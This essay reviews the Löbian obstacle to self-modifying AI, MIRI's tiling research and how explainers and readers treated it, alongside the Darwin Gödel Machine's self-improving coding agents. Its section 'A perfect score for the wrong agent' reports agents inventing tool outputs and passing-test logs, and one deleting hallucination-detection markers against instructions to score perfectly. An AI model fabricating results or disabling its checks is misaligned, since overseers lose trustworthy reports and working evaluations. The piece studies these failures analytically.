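Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proofs with tests because most changes can't in practice be proven beneficial, not because of Löb's theorem. For example, a tool for running software tests might seem certain to help a programming agent, but it could confuse an agent whose underlying model doesn't use it well.

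The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a single agent, which consists of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and some Python code that lets the model run commands and edit files. It then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the records of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes a new feature.
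3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. In the SWE-bench experiment, the most promising agents then attempt another 140.
5. The new agent joins the archive if its code compiles and it can still edit code.

A new agent doesn't need to score higher than its parent to join the archive. This mattered because the line that led to the best agent on SWE-bench included two agents that did worse than their parents, and a rule requiring immediate improvement would have rejected both.

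After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% at the start. These tasks involve fixing problems in real Python software. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the figure rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. When the researchers had the original agent make all the modifications, progress soon slowed, which suggests that the later agents had become better at improving agents.

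The gains also carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the starting agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the figures were 23.0% and 33.0%. The best agent from the SWE-bench experiment also solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, although it had developed without them.

Choosing the highest of many noisy scores tends to exaggerate how good the winner is, so scores that guided the search call for caution. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that the machine used to evaluate agents, the best agent scored 38.0%, but it scored only 30.7% on the full set. The starting agent scored about 14% on both. Zhang and colleagues also think SWE-bench tasks probably appear in the training data of language models. That could inflate both agents' scores, but it doesn't easily explain the difference between them, because they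 use the same model.

The agents could edit only their own Python code, not the language model, the archive or the rule for choosing parents, so the machine never had to approve a new evaluator. Milawa is similar in that its first checker remains the standard for all later ones.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. People then depend on whatever parts of the evaluation the system cannot change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of an agent and all its descendants, together called a clade. This is closer to what the parent agent needed to know about its child's successors, but the evidence comes from descendants that already exist.

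### A perfect score for the wrong agent

When its records grew long, Claude sometimes wrote a command and an invented result instead of running the command. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which built the machine with a University of British Columbia laboratory, describes one such case. The agent invented a log showing that its code had passed tests that were never run. It later read the log and concluded that the code worked.

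Zhang and colleagues then used the machine to try to fix this behaviour. They inserted markers into the records whenever an agent really used a tool. If the same markers appeared in text the model had written, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three tasks and received a score from 0 to 2, with higher scores for inventing less and using tools properly.

After 150 rounds, one agent had scored 1.67 through real improvements made over its lineage, including better records of tool use and code that removed invented results. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that inserted the markers, although its instructions told it not to change them, so the detector had nothing to find even though the model could still invent results.

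An agent that hadn't solved the problem therefore scored higher than one that had partly solved it. The researchers found out because they could inspect every change in the agent's history. They had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible.

Replacing the test with a formal proof wouldn't necessarily have helped. A proof that the second agent would score 2.0 would have been correct, but the mistake was assuming that a high score meant fewer inventions. Rabin's proof similarly relied on too narrow a definition of security.

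### How much tests can establish

If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such trials is below about 3/n, since a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. Supporting the one-in-5,000 risk that followed from Christiano's estimate of "tens" of changes would require about 15,000 trials. Fallenstein's limit of one in a hundred billion would require about 300 billion.

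Even 15,000 successful trials are good evidence only if the trials resemble the situations that matter and the system behaves the same way in both. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good results, can learn to exploit loopholes in their tasks, and that developers of the most advanced language models have encountered this as they have relied more on such training. More trials don't correct for such a loophole, because the system passes each one by exploiting it.

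Reading the changes is a useful second check, and it is how the researchers caught the agent with the perfect score. But that agent had edited a few lines of Python, while retraining a language model changes its weights, which nobody can read in the same way. *Research agenda*, a proposal for studying AI systems that improve other AI systems, therefore concentrates on behaviour, with plans to track how language models change over repeated rounds of training themselves and to develop benchmarks for their stability.

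### What remains of the obstacle

There is a good case that learned systems face nothing like the obstacle. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 new agents without needing a statement of the form □C → C, and its known failures were unrelated to Löb's theorem. Even theorem provers can avoid the obstacle if the trust comes from people outside the system. Demski himself has lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling. He expects probabilistic results to be strong enough and their solutions to look less suspicious. He would also rather prove that a system as a whole has certain safety properties than have it prove that each of its actions is safe.

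But evaluators still face a related problem. A programming benchmark works because people can check whether the code does what it should. Evaluators will want a more capable successor partly for work that is harder to check, in situations where they can't predict what it will do. They then have to trust it for general reasons, as the parent agent must under the Vingean principle.

A parent theorem prover needs to know that if its child proves an action good, the action is good. Similarly, an evaluator of a learned system needs to know that if a successor passes certain tests, it will behave well later. This resemblance is not a consequence of Löb's theorem, which can prevent the parent from proving its statement even when the statement is true. No such theorem prevents the evaluator from having good evidence. The evaluator's main danger is almost the reverse, since it is easy to trust tests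 that don't predict good behaviour.

An AI evaluating its own successor would be in a similar position. If Salib is right that AIs able to improve themselves will probably avoid doing so, they too will regard the question as open.

### Whether to leave the problem to AI

In his Arbital essay, Christiano accepts that no agent can formally believe that everything it believes is true. He would still leave stable self-improvement to a capable AI that shares people's values.

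One reply was that an AI might become very good at computer science and mathematics before its judgement in other areas is as good as a person's. It could then design powerful successors without being able to ensure they keep its goals, and it might change too quickly for people to help. In that case it would be useful to already have a solution.

Christiano agreed that such a gap was plausible, since an AI's abilities will probably develop unevenly. But he thought the important gap was between designing a powerful AI and designing one that does what the original AI wants, and he didn't expect the second task to be much harder. An AI's successors would probably resemble it and use the same insights. He would be surprised if the AI understood what made its successors capable but couldn't understand why it was itself motivated to do the right things, especially with people available to explain.

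This is less reassuring for learned systems, because the people who train a model may not be able to explain its motivation either. The agent with the perfect score also shows, on a small scale, that a skilled system can behave badly. It changed its code competently, but in a way that defeated the purpose of the exercise. Christiano would presumably answer that the agent didn't share its designers' values. That leads back to what one of his critics saw as the main disagreement, whether people can build a first system that is both powerful enough and known to share their goals.

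In a 2024 call for collaborators, Demski argued for continuing tiling research. In his view, people are in effect fighting any AI that would remove its safety constraints if given the chance, and they can never safely give it that chance. Designing constraints that an AI would choose to keep is therefore worthwhile, even if nobody plans to let it modify itself. He also wants to use the theory to study when people can justifiably trust an AI. At the time, he knew of nobody else still working on tiling.

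He thought the research had a long way to go before it could offer advice that wasn't obvious. He expected the easiest results to concern AIs trusting other AIs whose values somebody had fully specified. Such results might reveal little about how people whose own values are uncertain or in conflict can trust AIs. But he hoped researchers could eventually agree on safety criteria and designs that would be used in commercial AI, perhaps through regulation.

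In the discussion that followed, the commenter who favoured a fixed meta level in the learning algorithm hoped it would make it easier to prove that a system ends up with desirable properties. The reply was that without knowing what algorithm the training has produced, nobody can rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. A theorem about what the system eventually converges to might not help, because any interesting system would take too long to converge.

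Another commenter proposed starting with a much smaller problem, by introducing a slight flaw into a program that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly, without changing its goal, and studying how the flawed program could correctly restore itself. Once that worked, one could try a larger flaw.

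## What the explainers said about their assumptions, and what readers noticed

By 2024 Demski knew of nobody else working on tiling, but many people had read about it. Since 2008, researchers and enthusiasts had been writing explanations of Löb's theorem and the obstacle, mostly for LessWrong, the forum where MIRI's researchers also discussed their work. If these explanations revealed that the obstacle depends on proof, the texts and their comments should show signs of it.

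The texts had quite different readers. Soon after the cartoon guide appeared, someone posted it to a mailing list about the programming language Scheme. A day later, Benjamin Russell (2008), in *Cartoon Guide to Lob's Theorem*, passed it on to Haskell users to enjoy. *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI*, which Hovhannes Grigoryan published in April 2026, is a set of lecture notes with exercises. A 2023 LessWrong post summarises the tiling paper and applies it to AI systems that might simulate other agents while making predictions.

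| Explainer | Audience | What it proves | Assumption that agents reason by proof | Slip or loose wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's cartoon guide (2008) | People who want to see the proof at a glance | Löb's theorem, in ten steps | Absent, as there are no agents in it | Treats a system's claim to be sound as a reason to trust it |
| MIRI's interview with Fallenstein (2013) | General readers | Nothing, but states the theorem in a sentence | Stated, with the label "toy model" | Leaves out that the system must be consistent |
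| Soares's walkthrough of the tiling paper (2013) | People who find the paper too technical | Löb's theorem, with outlines of the two repairs | Stated as the setting | "Actually true" instead of "provable" |
| LaVictoire's primer (2015) | People who have written proofs and programs but never studied logic | Löb's theorem and several of its uses | Stated, with the label "toy problem" | Skips a step on the way to Gödel's second theorem |
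| Arbital's entry on the theorem | Readers interested in logic | Gödel's second theorem, from Löb's | Absent | "Consistent" instead of "sound" |
| *Strange Loops* (2022) | Newcomers to logic and AI safety | An outline of Gödel's first theorem | Stated, with a warning that similar problems arise without proof | Forgets that an inconsistent system proves everything, and so isn't incomplete |
| The post on simulated agents (2023) | AI safety researchers | Nothing, but summarises the obstacle | Implied by the request for a formal guarantee | Ignores that a parent can approve a weaker child |
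| Grigoryan's lecture notes (2026) | Students | An outline of Gödel's first theorem, with Löb's as an exercise | Stated at first, then treated as a fact about all AI | "Truth" instead of "provability" |

The illustrated *Embedded Agency* is hard to fit into this comparison because it covers the difficulties of any agent that is part of the world it reasons about, with proof-based agents as only one example.

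### True, provable and consistent

Soares writes the theorem as □φ → φ ⇔ φ, where φ is any sentence. He says that a system can infer φ from the existence of a proof only if φ is "actually true", but the right condition is that the system can prove φ. For example, PA is presumably consistent, but it doesn't prove "if PA proves that it is consistent, then it is consistent". If it did, by Löb's theorem it would prove its own consistency.

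This slip matters more than it seems to, because if truth were enough, a parent could trust its child's proofs about every action that really was good, and there would be no obstacle. The obstacle arises because the parent can't trust those proofs even when they are right. Soares's formula also lacks the words "the system proves" on each side. Read literally, it includes the formula from Yudkowsky's puzzle, which led to the conclusion that 2 = 1. This doesn't undermine the walkthrough, because a few lines later Soares correctly says there are no sentences that the system can't prove but would believe on the strength of a proof.

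Grigoryan makes the same slip thirteen years later. He states the theorem correctly in symbols but then says it shows that trust in one's own proofs "implies actual truth".

Solovay's PA*, which is consistent but proves that PA is inconsistent, is a good test for the other slips. According to the Arbital entry, if PA is consistent, it can't prove □C → C for a false C. That conclusion requires PA to be sound. PA* is consistent if PA is, but it proves a false sentence C, so it also proves □C → C.

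Grigoryan's argument for Gödel's first theorem has a similar gap. The theorem is that a consistent system with enough arithmetic has a sentence it can neither prove nor refute, and his example is the sentence G, "I am not provable". He argues that if the system refuted G, then G would be false and therefore provable, which would make the system inconsistent. But PA* refutes its own version of G. It proves that it is inconsistent, so it proves that it can prove everything, including G. The theorem still holds, because in 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a different sentence that works for every consistent system.

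In the cartoon, Yudkowsky suggests that we could trust PA even more if it claimed to be sound, since generalising from experience sometimes goes wrong and PA never has. This partly sets up the next panel, where Gödel spoils the plan. Still, such a claim would be no better a reason for trust than a system's proof of its own consistency. The Arbital entry goes further, saying that the sentences PA fails to prove would "increase massively our confidence in it".

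Unlike the slips above, one in Grigoryan's list of what Gödel's theorems imply for AI concerns agents. He accurately begins his account of the obstacle with an agent that has a proof system, but later writes, "The AI is a formal system (if precisely described)". A precise description doesn't turn a program's outputs into theorems, and a language model's answers needn't follow from one another as theorems do. Grigoryan also includes logical induction among the ways around the obstacle, so he knows that an AI could reason differently, but a student who remembered only his list of implications would not.

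In *Open technical problem*, Critch translates the theorem into everyday language by replacing proof with belief. In his version, if people believe that believing a prophecy would make it come true, they will believe the prophecy. He adds that he is speaking informally about agents whose reasoning is logically valid. Without that condition, the translation would be false of most people, who can believe that confidence would make them win a race and still expect to lose.

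### Where beginners got lost

Many readers of the cartoon got stuck before asking whether it applied to AI. One tried the puzzle at the end with smoke and fire in place of X and Y, got "no smoke means fire", and gave up. Another couldn't tell what the symbol □ was because his browser displayed a box with four small characters inside it. A later reader asked what "the arrows and little squares" stood for, and the person who answered suspected at first that the website had garbled some other symbol. To prevent such confusion, Critch told readers in 2022 that the symbol was supposed to look like a box.

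The reader who asked about the squares got stuck where Yudkowsky says that a proof of "the above" in PA would lead to a proof of 1 + 2 = 5. By "the above" he means the conditional "if PA proves that 1 + 2 = 5, then 1 + 2 = 5". The reader took it to mean that PA doesn't prove 1 + 2 = 5, and couldn't see how failing to prove something would lead to proving it. To this reader, the theorem seemed to be that if PA proves its proofs are right, then they are right, which sounded like wordplay. The advice was to read Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, but the local library had just got rid of its last copy.

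Another reader knew vector calculus, linear algebra and programming but still didn't follow the cartoon. He wondered whether he needed to know what PA actually was, instead of thinking of it as a talking head, and turned to a book of logic puzzles by Raymond Smullyan. In the discussion that followed, someone complained that popular accounts of Gödel's theorems always skip the hard part, which is how a system of arithmetic can refer to itself. Yudkowsky does write out the self-referential sentence in English, but it is five lines long and contains a copy of most of itself, so a beginner could easily pass over it.

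More mathematical readers had other complaints. One objected to Yudkowsky's summary of the theorem, which was that a system can't assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent. He called this a "misleading paraphrasing" because, he argued, a formal system has no notion of truth apart from the way its symbols behave. In March 2023, someone was still asking on LessWrong why Yudkowsky had put it that way.

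Some people who didn't rely on cartoons also misunderstood. One of them, who wrote the 2023 post, had read the tiling paper itself and admits to having been "confidently wrong for at least one month". LaVictoire's primer also confused a reader, who spent fifteen minutes on the claim that if mathematics could prove that it never proves a contradiction, it would prove one. The primer left out the step that turns "there is no proof of a contradiction" into the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, and LaVictoire agreed to add a sentence.

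Under *Strange Loops*, a reader who had studied the proof of Gödel's theorem at university wrote that he still felt there was some sleight of hand in it. For him, understanding a proof means being able to say immediately which part is critical and what would happen if the conditions changed slightly. By that standard, hardly any of the explainers would have produced much understanding of the obstacle, because the natural change to try is an agent that doesn't rely on proof.

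### The streetlight

Some readers of the primer did ask about that change. One wrote, "Why do we think that agents work deductively?" He could find nothing in research on AI or human thought to suggest it. He also didn't accept it as a simplification, since it seemed to make the problem impossible rather than easier. Another, who described himself as a layman, asked why every AI system should correspond to a formal system. He pointed out that numerical methods work well on particular cases of many problems that have no general solution in pure mathematics.

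LaVictoire replied that MIRI studied deterministic objects in formal systems because theorems about them were easier to prove. He compared this with looking "first under the streetlight before meandering farther into the darkness", alluding to the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, although he dropped them somewhere else. People usually tell the joke to criticize researchers who study what is convenient. LaVictoire's strategy is reasonable if researchers later move on to harder cases, and if the easy cases might also hold the answers. He hoped that much of what researchers found in formal systems would still hold once they added randomness, limited computing time and other realistic features.

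He gave three examples. Many of the results work as well with random quantities as with fixed facts. Löb's theorem has a version for proofs of limited length, and programs that use it still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Adding randomness doesn't solve the separate problem of how an agent should reason about choices it won't make. The layman was satisfied and thought this was the most direct answer anyone had given to why MIRI used so much logic. LaVictoire promised to try to work it into the introduction.

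LaVictoire's examples don't include the obstacle, though. Two years earlier, Armstrong had found that Löb's theorem fails when "provable" is replaced with "highly probable", which is the kind of realistic change LaVictoire had in mind. The streetlight analogy defends Löbian cooperation better than it defends the obstacle, because Löbian cooperation still works when proof length is limited.

Fallenstein had faced the same question in August 2013, when Luke Muehlhauser asked her in MIRI's interview whether practical AI would be based on logic and proofs. She answered in part that Löb's theorem is one of a family of related results. Alfred Tarski showed that a powerful formal language can't define which of its own sentences are true, and Alan Turing showed that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will run forever. Both arguments, like Löb's, use a system's ability to describe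 itself to show a limit on what it can do, and similar arguments apply to simple ways of reasoning with probabilities. She therefore doubted that the problem would disappear automatically once agents used probabilities. Her defence is stronger than LaVictoire's because she predicted trouble for other kinds of agent. She was about half right, since agents that know their own probabilities exactly do run into a paradox, but a very slight imprecision in that knowledge removes it.

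One of the primer's readers thought people had already solved the problem by "not ourselves running on formal systems". The reply was that people predict one another with evolved social instincts that nobody understands formally, so their example doesn't help someone who wants to know how to make good decisions. The reader then argued that when people need new axioms, they look for some that seem reasonable and convince themselves before relying on them, as mathematicians once did with set theory. A good AI would have to revise its ideas about physics in the light of experience, and the reader asked why it shouldn't do the same with its ideas about logic. This proposal resembles Christiano's view that an effective reasoner will adopt whatever patterns of reasoning work, but it lacks an account of when an AI should be convinced.

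Later readers raised a similar objection. Under *Strange Loops*, one asked why it matters that an agent can't model itself perfectly, when no real agent models anything perfectly. The reader added that a person who notices that thinking about her own thinking is getting nowhere simply stops. The author largely agreed, and suspected there were better arguments than the ones in the post. Under the 2023 post, a commenter objected that an agent reasoning about something more complex than itself should find some regularities and trust them a little, rather than try to deduce the answer.

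### Whether explanation exposed the assumption

Readers seem to have been able to question the assumption that agents are deductive once an explanation included an agent. The best evidence is the comments on the primer, where outsiders asked why agents should be deductive. At least one of them would probably not have read a technical paper on the subject. In response, LaVictoire offered to explain the assumption in his notes. The cartoon leaves agents out, and its readers mostly asked about symbols and the puzzle. One of them did suggest giving an AI many goals with diminishing returns so that it wouldn't pursue any of them to extremes, but that idea has nothing to do with proof.

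But the researchers already knew this. In March 2013, Christiano and his colleagues released their draft on agents that know their own probabilities almost exactly, which they offered as a possible way round the obstacle. Armstrong's counterexample followed in April, and the tiling paper came out after both. Yudkowsky announced it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* as a text for "mathematicians or the highly mathematically literate". The paper's abstract attributes the difficulty to building a formalism "in the most straightforward way", which implies that there are other ways.

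The paper also shows one case where it matters that agents rely on proof. An agent that acts only on proofs can safely use an untrusted suggester, because the worst the suggester can do is withhold something and make the agent miss an opportunity. An agent that instead accepts any bet worth at least $20 on average would accept a bet on a fair coin that pays $50 for heads and $10 for tails, since that bet is worth $30. If the suggester knows the coin has already landed tails, it can cause a bad decision by withholding that information. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff suggested a way to handle this, which Soares called rudimentary.

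The early critics didn't depend on simplified accounts either. Steinhardt had attended a MIRI workshop in 2013. When he complained that MIRI didn't know the relevant literature, Fallenstein assumed he meant the July workshop, where participants had struggled because they didn't know Haim Gaifman's work on logical uncertainty well enough. Steinhardt replied that he meant a more general failure to test ideas against concrete examples.

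Another critic in the same discussion had read Yudkowsky's own argument, and objected that Yudkowsky assumed the obstacle was important without showing it. He thought the problem came from an "implicit assumption" that an agent would use formal logic to reason about its modified self. He preferred a design that runs its possible successors in simulation and watches what they do. He illustrated this with a story he admitted was apocryphal, in which an American engineer spends $1.5 million on a pen that writes in space while his Soviet counterpart uses a pencil. Fallenstein had already given the main objection to simulation, that nobody can simulate an AI far more capable than any computer now available. But the critic had identified the assumption well over a year before LaVictoire published the primer.

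What readers noticed seems to have depended more on their background than on the quality of the explanation. The mathematician Nik Weaver and Steinhardt, who worked on machine learning and software verification, both had the technical material. Weaver responded to the tiling paper within months, but he kept the proof-based agents and changed the rule by which they act. Steinhardt wanted to know why anyone would start from such agents.

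The comments don't show how much the explainers contributed. They come from people who finished reading and cared enough to write, so they leave out those who gave up and those who noticed the assumption but thought it too obvious to mention. There is also no comparable result that MIRI left unexplained, so nobody can say how many people would have questioned the assumption without the explainers. The dates do show that the explainers were not the first to reveal it.

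### Bad communication or a minor result

In the same 2013 discussion, one commenter asked why experts in AI and program verification had mostly ignored the obstacle. He thought that either the result was important and MIRI had failed to communicate it, or MIRI was wrong about its importance. Without evidence to the contrary, he considered the second more likely, and suggested groupthink and overconfidence as possible reasons.

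A computer scientist who worked on systems, not AI, denied that these were the only options. He said researchers choose problems they can hope to solve within a few years, so an unfamiliar idea can take a long time to catch on through no one's fault. Formal verification had needed decades. He had once thought MIRI "slightly crankish" but now believed it might be doing useful work that nobody else was doing, and he would wait "at least a decade or two" before judging. The first commenter asked how MIRI or its donors could tell in the meantime whether the work was any good. The computer scientist admitted that nobody could really promise that with basic research.

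Fallenstein argued that mainstream researchers had no particular reason to care about this work, because few of them were trying to build a self-modifying AI that provably keeps its goals, and because MIRI deliberately chose topics that others neglected and that wouldn't bring powerful AI closer. She accepted that MIRI's failure to convince the field of the wider danger was evidence against its views, but not strong enough to change her mind.

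MIRI's side also replied that the institute hadn't tried very hard to communicate the result and had published nothing about it in a journal or conference proceedings. It didn't expect much interest, because strongly self-modifying systems were at least fifteen years away. The computer scientist suggested submitting the work to a leading conference on theoretical computer science, if only to find out how academics would react.

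That would have been a better test than anything in the discussion, because until somebody explains a result properly, it's hard to tell whether people ignore it because they haven't understood it or because they don't care. Soares's walkthrough and LaVictoire's primer partly provided that explanation. If poor communication had been the main problem, interest should have grown after them. A few logicians did take up the problem, but eleven years after the discussion, Demski didn't know of anyone else working on tiling. This favours the view that the result mattered little to most AI researchers, though the longer of the computer scientist's two deadlines won't pass until 2033. It doesn't show that the sceptic was right about groupthink. Steinhardt doubted that a self-modifying AI needed proofs at all, and expected other work to solve MIRI's problems as a side effect, but he still thought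 it reasonable for MIRI to pursue them.

### Why interest faded

A LessWrong wiki entry gives the most direct explanation of why the obstacle lost prominence. It says the obstacle was a major focus for MIRI from "maybe 2011 to 2016" and became much less important after the invention of logical induction. The dates fit, since Garrabrant and his colleagues published their method in 2016. The explanation is also plausible because an agent that can trust its later probabilities has much of what the parent agent lacked. But logical induction concerns beliefs, and it left open whether an agent should trust its successor's actions. If logical induction had been the only cause, more people would probably have moved on to that question.

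The obvious rival explanation is the success of deep learning, since a theorem about agents that act only on proofs looks much less urgent when the leading systems are neural networks. But MIRI already knew, while it was studying logic, that AI might not be built on it. In the interview, Muehlhauser mentioned as common knowledge that logic-based AI was generally far less capable than machine learning. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a participant said that "some massive kluge of machine learning" and narrow AI was probably the fastest route to general AI, and that this was very different from what people would build if they had safety in mind from the start.

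Fallenstein thought MIRI's approach was unusual and risky, and said that anyone who wanted to avoid dead ends would choose a problem closer to existing knowledge. But she preferred to start at once, "despite the chance of taking the wrong tack", because if researchers waited until they understood how general AI would work, there might be too little time left to make it safe. She hoped for insights that would lead to other insights. On this view, the growth of deep learning made the gamble look worse more than it exposed a mistake. The systems that arrived were of the kind MIRI had hoped people would avoid, and they left less time to build on early insights.
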